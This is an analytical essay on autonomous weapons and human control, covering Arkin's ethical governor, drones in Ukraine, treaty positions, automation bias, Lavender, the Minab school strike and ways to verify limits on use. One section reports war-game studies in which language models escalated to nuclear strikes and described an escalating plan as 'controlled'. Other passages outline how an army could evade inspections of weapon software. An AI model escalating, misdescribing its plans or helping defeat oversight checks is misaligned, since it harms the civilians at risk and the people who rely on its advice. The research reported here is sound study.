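Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He began with evidence that soldiers sometimes mistreat civilians. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

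A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because waiting another two seconds could be fatal. A robot can wait, since its owner risks losing only a machine. It wouldn't act out of revenge for a dead friend. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person, without the human tendency to ignore facts that contradict expectations.

Arkin proposed building the law into the weapon with a program he called an "ethical governor". The governor compares each attack proposed by the targeting software with a list of prohibitions, such as firing at a hospital. It also checks whether the mission's orders require the attack and estimates the harm to civilians. The weapon can fire only if the attack passes every check.

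The governor can apply a rule about hospitals only if the sensors recognise the building as one. Surrender is even harder to recognise, because people may signal it by waving a white cloth, raising their hands or dropping a rifle. Arkin knew this and wanted to start with narrow situations in which a machine would have less to interpret. He never claimed that the weapons of his day were good enough, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could meet the standards of international law, though he opposed a permanent ban.

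That concession undermines most attempts to use Arkin's argument to defend weapons already in use. Even if future machines behave well, that doesn't justify fielding one that nobody has shown to behave well. At most, his argument supports letting an army field an autonomous weapon for a particular task once the weapon has been shown to do that task more lawfully than soldiers do.

Many of the benefits don't require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone can also wait before firing without risking their life. An army could use an ethical governor to block unlawful attacks that soldiers propose, without letting any program start an attack. Arkin's robots would prevent crimes that soldiers commit against orders, but not crimes that governments order. Because the robots would lack mercy as well as anger, they would carry out an order to massacre civilians if their commanders removed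 the prohibitions from the list.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The war in Ukraine gives opponents a more practical argument. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Many are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. A jammer can drown out the radio signal, and trees or a hill can block it when the drone dives behind them. So the pilot is most likely to lose contact in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

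Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, typically a few hundred metres to a kilometre away, and marks it. A small onboard computer stores what the target looks like, searches for the same pattern in each video frame and adjusts the motors to keep it centred. If the radio link then fails, the drone continues by itself. The tracker can still lose a vehicle that drives into smoke, or switch to a similar one beside it, and the pilot can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

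The most quoted figures on the benefit of autonomous navigation come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She wrote that it raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated the same year that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their targets. That means 20 to 40 percent succeed, a somewhat better starting point than Bondar's.

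Bondar's figures apparently rest on Ukrainian accounts rather than a controlled trial, and a success rate can be measured against all drones launched or only those that lock on to a target. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Jamming brings down 40 before their pilots see a target, the other 60 lock on, and 45 hit. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a success rate of 75 percent, although only 45 percent of the drones launched hit their targets. Even 45 percent would be about three times the old rate, and an army short of pilots and drones has good reason to want that improvement.

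These figures don't support letting the drone choose its own target. With terminal guidance, a person has already selected the vehicle, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American directive and a human is in the loop. Jamming prevents the pilot from approving the attack at the moment of impact, but the pilot can still approve it a few seconds earlier. A treaty limiting weapons that choose their own targets could still allow these drones.

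The argument is stronger where jamming begins several kilometres from the target, before the pilot can see it. An army can avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it. Both sides use such drones widely, but the cable adds weight, limits the range, and can snag or break. Without the cable, an army has to give up the attack or let the drone find a target by itself.

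The two-tier proposal would rule out less than its opponents suggest, since attacks on tanks along a stretch of front line empty of civilians would meet its limits on targets and places. A jammed drone can't satisfy the proposal's supervision rule, but negotiators could soften the rule to allow a short search of a small area after contact is lost. The ban on targeting people is a harder problem, because small drones in Ukraine often attack individual soldiers. An army that accepted the ban would have to keep a pilot for every drone that attacks infantry, even if its enemy did not.

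### Attacks too fast for people

A ship's radar typically detects a missile flying just above the waves when it is about 30 kilometres away. The crew then has 100 seconds if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, or 30 seconds if it travels at 1,000. Large numbers of weapons cause a similar problem even when each one is slow. If 40 drones arrive at a base within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, one operator can deal with only eight of them. The base would need five operators who never hesitated or chose the same drone twice.

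This argument is sound, but few supporters of a treaty dispute it. An incoming missile is military by nature, so the Red Cross's limits on targets would allow a ship's automatic gun to shoot it down. The rule on supervision might be hard to meet if a crew had only seconds to intervene, though the crew can at least decide when to switch the gun on.

Some American planners would extend the argument from defence to attack. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that in it the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions"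 and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in attack than in defense, because the attacker usually chooses the time. A commander who plans to destroy a headquarters can take an hour to approve the strike. Some targets allow less time, such as a mobile missile launcher that will drive away within minutes, but an officer can often approve a single strike in that time. Approval is harder when an army wants to strike hundreds of moving targets at once. But the army has partly chosen to fight that way, whereas a ship's crew can't control how fast a missile approaches. NDTV also reports that the doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone, and that it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

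### The fear of being the only one to abstain

Two hostile states may both prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them, because each is safer having them whatever the other does. A state that obeys a law against them could lose a war to a rival that builds them. A rule that required more soldiers for every strike would hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukraine has far fewer people.

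The American government uses this argument. In the White House memorandum, Trump claims that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though he names no country or weapon. The Pentagon is also reorganising to give such weapons a larger role. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo with instructions for officials to have the new command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

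This is a good reason for a state not to give up the weapons alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a treaty under which rivals would give them up together. The objection then depends on whether a rival could cheat unnoticed, which is a serious worry with software, and on what the treaty would limit. A navy without automatic guns could lose its ships, but an army that agreed not to use autonomous drones in cities would give up much less.

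### Who refuses what

A government can oppose new limits on autonomous weapons by refusing any new rule or by accepting only non-binding ones. The difference is easy to miss in reports from the Geneva talks, where a decision needed everyone's consent and the final mandate left the legal form open. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

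The table gives the positions of five military powers. All five belong to the convention, so any of them could have blocked the non-binding text of September 2026, but none did.

| State | New rules of any kind | A binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts voluntary ones; with six allies it proposed draft articles based on existing law in 2023 | Opposes |
| Russia | Said in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions | Opposes |
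| Israel | Has long held that existing law is adequate | Resisted in November 2026, according to the EU diplomats |
| India | Prefers to work within the convention, and voted against a General Assembly resolution on the weapons in 2023 | Has called one premature |
| China | Accepts a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons | Has supported a ban on use in principle since 2018, with a very narrow definition |

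Russia comes closest to refusing any new rule. The United States has hardened its position. It didn't oppose the General Assembly's 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one. China's position sounds the most favourable to a treaty, but its 2022 working paper defines an unacceptable weapon so narrowly that an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. A weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five criteria: it is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

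The argument that existing law is enough supports Russia's position better than the American one. If voluntary guidelines only restate what the law already requires, making them binding should place no new burden on a law-abiding state. The United States can answer that it can revise its own directive every year, while a treaty would lock in definitions that may soon be outdated. That flexibility is valuable, but it also lets a government loosen the rules whenever they are inconvenient.

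### If the attacker loses fewer soldiers

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they would lose machines instead of people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to the weapons for the same reason. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even then, they argue, wars would become more frequent, because a government that expects few of its own soldiers to die faces less opposition at home.

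Invading a much weaker country would do the attacker little political harm. The defenders, unable to kill enemy soldiers, might turn to terrorism and assassination in the attacker's cities. The paper predicts more small clashes between equal powers, and any clash could grow into a larger war. Better software would make these dangers worse, since a more capable weapon can replace more soldiers.

If wars became more common, the extra deaths could cancel out the lives that autonomous weapons save in each war. For example, a war between ordinary armies might kill 10,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 30,000 other people. If autonomous weapons cut the attacker's losses to 1,000, each war would kill 31,000 people instead of 40,000. But if wars also became 30 percent more common, total deaths would rise slightly.

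Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would make wars much more common, and the evidence on drones is mixed. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but they retaliated less when an opponent shot one down. The second finding fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory attack because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Cheap machines can also help a small country defend itself, which might discourage an invasion.

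Requiring a person to approve each strike wouldn't solve the problem, because remotely piloted drones also keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines. A government would find that very hard to explain to the soldiers' families, and no state has proposed it in Geneva.

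## Does human control work in practice?

The Pentagon, several nuclear powers and supporters of a treaty all rely on human decisions. They assume that a person will sometimes disagree with the machine, and will usually be right when they do. If the person approves nearly everything, human control adds little more than a signature and a short delay. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in experiments, and the wars in Iraq, Gaza and Iran offer some further evidence.

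### What language models do in a simulated nuclear crisis

Two studies from 2024 gave early reasons to worry about the advice language models might give leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

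That summary of both studies comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who thought such experiments were too short or too simple for reputation and learning to matter. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 longer games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. The main rules were:

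- Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.
- Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical rank.
- Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention, which it was free to ignore.
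- The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.
- Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going wrong and ending up one to three steps higher than the model had chosen.
- Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns.

Peters cites the widely reported figure that models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. This represents 20 of the 21 games. In each of the 20, at least one side reached the step called "Limited Nuclear Use" (a tactical strike on a military target) or a higher one. The exception was apparently a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

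The figure counts games, each of which had two players. Counted by player, 32 of 42 reached that step, or 76 percent. Two of the higher steps are threats against cities, so a game could count towards the total without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The total also includes steps reached by accident. Players reached the top step, all-out nuclear war, three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule moved it up. Payne also reports that in 95 percent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons.

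The rules encouraged escalation, because the more aggressive side gained ground. Some of the instructions also encouraged it, such as one scenario's statement that whichever side struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War details had primed the models, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how often they would have used nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded restraint. No people played Payne's game either, so nobody knows whether generals would have done better under the same rules. Still, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

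The more useful result is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. But one of the deadline scenarios was a race for mineral deposits, with no threat of annihilation, and GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold there too. A government that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The wording of its plans could also mislead a reader. On the last turn of one game, it proposed several tactical nuclear strikes and described the plan as "controlled", but the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

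A simulated game can therefore show that a model sometimes recommends nuclear strikes and that its behaviour can change sharply with the situation, but not how likely nuclear war would be in a real crisis. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer versions to replace all three models soon. His games included no president who could reject the plan, so they don't show whether a president would.

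### People who get advice from software

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to such advice in a military task. The researchers tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

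Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice deferred to the AI 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong.

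These rates measure how readily people defer, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. In a second study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 percent of cases and the civilians in about 18 percent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The paper also reports rates of 3.9 and 9 percent, which are lower because they include cases where the advice was right.

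This is encouraging for anyone who relies on trained officers, but the evidence is thin. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes in total. They volunteered in return for a few bonus points on their course, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Kahn and her co-authors think military training explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases. That rate is probably a poor measure of distrust of AI, because it appears to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

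A bigger problem for applying the results to real targets is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An officer reviewing proposed targets usually sees the program's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree with it, so the experiment may understate how often a wrong proposal gets through. It does suggest a simple remedy, which is to have the officer judge the picture before the program's label appears. Kahn and colleagues cite other research that supports this, in which the most effective designs make people verify an output independently. Complicated explanations can make misplaced trust worse, especially among people who know little about AI.

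The same paper mentions that people make more of these mistakes with a program that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. So an army that improves its software may also weaken the human check on it.

### Two failures of air defence

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The passengers would have lived if the crew, who had full control, had believed the computer.

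The opposite happened in Iraq in 2003. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies whatever the radar detects. On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of using the automated settings by default made this worse.

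Britain's military inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but no second source to tell them that the apparent missile was a friendly aircraft. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings with the people who ran the sensors.

In both cases, the danger lasted seconds or minutes, and a crew that waited could have died. Armies also use AI to draw up lists of targets that pose no immediate threat to the person checking them. That person should have more time, unless the list is very long.

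### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found the program right about 90 percent of the time. After that, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, before authorising a strike.

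The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its software helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. The officers' account, the military's denial and the later reporting can't all be fully right, and no independent inquiry with access to the army's records appears to have settled the matter.

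The two critical readings place the failure of human control at different points. If the officers described their work accurately, the check would rarely have caught the most important error, because a civilian the program mistakes for a militant is usually also a man. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did exercise control, but mainly when they set the threshold. A commander who accepts 90 percent accuracy has decided in advance that about one in ten people on the list will be there by mistake. A later reviewer working from the same intelligence may be unable to tell which ones.

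### The school in Minab

The American military has publicly confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in its war against Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The main one was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the company Palantir that classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. Because the same system produces both, the justification doesn't give a human reviewer an independent check on the ranking.

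Maven lets far fewer people process far more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that before the Iran war, an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

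On the first day, 28 February 2026, an American missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. Other counts are slightly lower. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

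An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries.

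A week after the first letters from Congress about the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who had built the target lists. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed old intelligence, old pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes. Erfan (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, presented this as an official verdict in the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes further than Bloomberg's sources did.

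| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The military used AI tools in the war | The US military, in public | Official |
| The target data were out of date | People briefed on the investigation, former officers and officials | Press reports that agree with one another |
| Too much reliance on AI contributed | Officials involved in the unreleased review | Press report; Albergotti's sources blame people |
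| AI picked the school as a target | More than 120 members of Congress asked whether it had | Unproven |

The military's public reply has been limited. The Decoder reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but that it's unclear whether anyone did "target vetting", an optional check on the underlying intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which manages the database, did not directly address the flaws and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

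The accounts that blame people and those that blame AI could both be right. People let the records go out of date, and commanders who relied on software to move quickly may then have skipped a check that would have exposed the error. But Minab is weak evidence that speed was the main problem. The base was a fixed target that had probably been on an American list for years, so reviewers had plenty of time. They lacked up-to-date information, even though another American analyst had written it down. A person who spent an hour on the file with the same old picture would probably have approved the strike too.

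### How much a reviewer catches

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets a day and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors lets 5 wrong strikes through, while a hurried one who catches 20 percent lets 40 through. In either case, the army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike.

The table adds three variations. In the last two, 10 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewers also use, so they cannot catch those errors.

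| Situation | Wrong proposals a day | Caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, catches 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Hurried reviewer, catches 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Hurried reviewer, software wrong only 1% of the time | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Careful reviewer, outdated database | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Two careful reviewers in turn, outdated database | 50 | about 40 | about 10 |

Software that makes a fifth as many errors still leads to more wrong strikes under hurried review than the worse software does under careful review. The second careful reviewer prevents only about four wrong strikes a day, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the shared database. An army would gain more by connecting the database to a source that records schools. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare the database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person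 to examine. AI would then strengthen human control, as Lin hopes it can in nuclear forces.

Reviewing targets carefully requires many reviewers. If each check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 targets need 21 reviewers. At 30 seconds per check, one reviewer can get through all 1,000 in a little over eight hours. A commander who is short of analysts will be tempted to use the shorter check, and an official description of the process would look the same in both cases.

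The number of targets also matters when the error rate is low. If analysts working without the program found only 100 targets a day, with 10 percent of them wrong, and a careful reviewer again caught 90 percent of the errors, one wrong strike a day would get through. The program has half that error rate but causes five wrong strikes a day, because the army attacks about ten times as many places. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the extra strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address that question, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

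### When a review is real

A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer has enough time to catch the kind of error in question. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a picture shows a bus, but not to find out who lives in a house. When the speed of an attack limits the time for review, as with a missile approaching a ship, the useful human decision comes earlier, when the crew switches on the automatic mode.

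The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the program or its sources, including at least the original picture with its date and a separate record of schools, hospitals and homes. The same applies to a president's advisers, who should be able to see what a language model recommends when someone removes the deadline from the prompt.

Reviewers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If a refusal requires a written explanation and a call to a senior officer, while an approval takes one click, a tired reviewer will approve. An army could require a reason for approvals too, and protect people whose refusals turn out to be mistaken. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also create excessive trust if its standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better training of individual officers would not fix that.

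Finally, someone has to limit the number of targets to what the reviewers can check. With 21 reviewers and ten minutes per target, the army in the example can check about 1,000 a day. If the program proposes 3,000, the other 2,000 should wait. An army that strikes them without that check has delegated those decisions to the program, even if its policy describes them as human decisions.

Armed forces could measure most of this. The simplest test is to plant known errors in the list and count how many the reviewers catch, with a safeguard that removes the rest before anyone fires. Twenty planted errors would distinguish the two reviewers in the example, since one should catch about 18 and the other about 4. With a hundred, armed forces could measure a catch rate of around 90 percent to within about 6 points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including buildings whose use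 has changed since the last database entry, because a test without those would have missed the problem in Minab.

The share of proposals that reviewers reject is a poor substitute. A rate of 1 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. The rate is informative only if the army later checks a random sample of approved and rejected targets against new intelligence to see which decisions were right. That would also show whether reviewers were overruling the software when it was correct, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

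Research on nuclear advice still lacks a war game in which experienced officers make the decisions, half with a language model as an adviser and half without. If the model recommended escalation and the officers who had it escalated no more than the others, there would be much more reason to trust the promise to keep a human in the launch decision. For conventional targets, an army could publish how often its reviewers catch errors and the average time they spend on each review without revealing any locations. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have done so.

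## Can a limit on use be enforced without controlling research?

An army can test its own reviewers by planting errors in a target list, but a rival government or the company that supplied the software can't, so both need another way to check whether a weapon still requires a person's approval. Without one, people who want to keep AI out of weapons may try to control things that are easier to see, such as chips, published models or laboratories.

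### One drone, two versions of its software

Suppose a drone attacks only if its recognition program detects a tank and an operator has pressed a button to approve. An engineer who deletes the approval requirement turns the drone into an autonomous weapon without changing the camera, radio or explosive. Some weapons, such as the Altius, can already operate with or without that approval.

Inspectors could examine the software on a random sample of drones. If an army had altered 1 percent of them, a check of 300 would find at least one altered drone about 95 percent of the time. But an army that planned to cheat could keep the altered software on a server until the night before an offensive, then install it on every drone.

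A digital fingerprint, or hash, would help a little. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file almost certainly gives a different number. Inspectors who had read and approved one version of the software could later check that a drone was still running it. But they would have to trust that the drone's computer was reporting the true number, and they would have to understand the software before approving it. An engineer can read the condition about the button, which is ordinary code, but what the drone counts as a tank depends on a neural network, which consists of millions of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for explaining such networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

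### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could learn more from a weapon's physical parts and from the army's records. The table compares five possible checks.

| Check | What it could establish | How an army could defeat it | Secrets it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | The explosive can't arm without a signed approval | Replace the part, or let a program sign | How the fuse works |
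| Communication links | A weapon with no receiver can't get approval after launch | Keep the link but not use it | Radio frequencies and protection against jamming |
| Test records | Whether the army has tested attacks without approval | Test in secret or in simulation | Where and how often the weapon fails |
| Logs | When each approval came and how long the reviewer had | Write false entries from the start | Targets, tactics and intelligence sources |
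| Separation of launch systems | No data path from an AI program to the missiles | Connect them after the inspectors leave | Weak points of the nuclear force |

An interlock is a physical part that blocks an action until some condition holds. On a drone, the interlock could be a small chip that keeps the explosive from arming until the chip receives a message with the operator's digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. An update to the recognition program wouldn't bypass the chip. The signature could stay valid for, say, 30 seconds after jamming cuts the link, so the drone could still finish an attack that a pilot had approved.

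But the chip would also accept a signature from a program in the control station instead of a person. Logs could expose this if they showed, for example, 400 targets approved in a minute, which is faster than anyone could review them. To protect its secrets, an army could give inspectors only the hash of each day's log. After a disputed strike, it would hand over that day's log, and inspectors could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it since. An army could refuse to hand over the log, but refusing would raise suspicion.

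Nuclear launch systems are easier to inspect in one respect, because there are few of them. The United States controls its land-based missiles from 45 underground launch centres, while Ukraine alone builds millions of drones a year. Rivals have also let each other inspect nuclear weapons before. New START allowed American and Russian inspectors up to 18 visits a year, and the host could cover the warheads while the visitors counted them. Tracing the wiring of a launch centre would be far more intrusive than counting warheads, because it could show an enemy how to disable the missiles.

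Governments might start with confidence-building measures, which are less ambitious than arms control. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to the measures used in the Cold War, which aimed at openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Two nuclear powers could, for example, explain to each other which launch steps a person must carry out by hand. Neither could verify the explanation, but a defector or a spy might later expose a false one.

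In wartime, an enemy can also inspect weapons it captures. Engineers with an intact drone can sometimes extract its software or test whether it picks a target without a radio signal. This could prove that an army had broken its promise, though only after the attacks had begun.

All these checks apply to weapons and armies, and none requires an inspector to enter a university. They would limit use without controlling research, but the limit would be weak because an army can change the software before inspectors can return.

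### Why chemical inspections work better

Inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban can look for physical evidence. States must declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors compare the records with the tanks and pipes they find and the samples they take. A nerve agent plant takes time to build, and production leaves traces that a laboratory can detect.

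The convention also lets states protect secrets. A state that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. Chemical inspectors can usually manage without the computers, but inspectors of autonomous weapons would need to examine them. No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so this well-designed power has had no real test.

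The system has worked worst for chlorine, which is not on the convention's lists because too many industries need it. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but inspectors later found gaps in its declaration. Investigators also concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017. They identified the use of chlorine afterwards, from witnesses, medical evidence and the remains of the weapons. AI software also has ordinary civilian uses, and it leaves even less evidence in the wreckage.

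Chemical inspections limit both use and research, although the burden on research is small. A laboratory that works with nerve agents has to declare them and accept inspections, but a chemist who studies anything else may never be inspected.

### Why limits on chips and models reach civilian research

Governments can count chips much more easily than they can check what software does. But the same chip can train a program for a hospital or for an army, so a limit on chips affects both. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to follow their export controls on AI hardware with similar ones on software and algorithms.

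A limit's reach depends on where the government sets it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted models that anyone could download. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

A drone's recognition program needs far less training than that. Suppose it does 30 billion calculations to examine one picture, and training takes three times as many per picture. If engineers show it 100,000 pictures 100 times each, the total is about 10¹⁸ calculations. A gaming computer that does 10 trillion calculations a second could finish in about a day. The threshold in the 2025 rule was roughly 100 million times higher. A limit low enough to stop the drone's program would also require licences for almost every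 university project on image recognition and for many student assignments.

Limits on training the largest models make more sense for military uses that depend on frontier models, such as cyberattacks and intelligence analysis. But they would still apply to any civilian laboratory training a model of that size, and a government might exempt its own army.

Keeping a model unpublished also hinders research. If Meta had not released Llama 2, the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT would have needed another model, but so would academics who used Llama to study how language models fail. A company can instead let outsiders use a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off. But the company then decides who can use the model for research, and researchers need its permission to examine or alter the model's inner workings. Controls on chips and releases therefore restrict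 research directly, but they restrict military use only if the army can't get chips or models elsewhere.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers have some power that foreign inspectors lack, because an army wants what they sell. A company can write a limit into its contract and refuse to sell if the army rejects it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested this power more fully than any other case.

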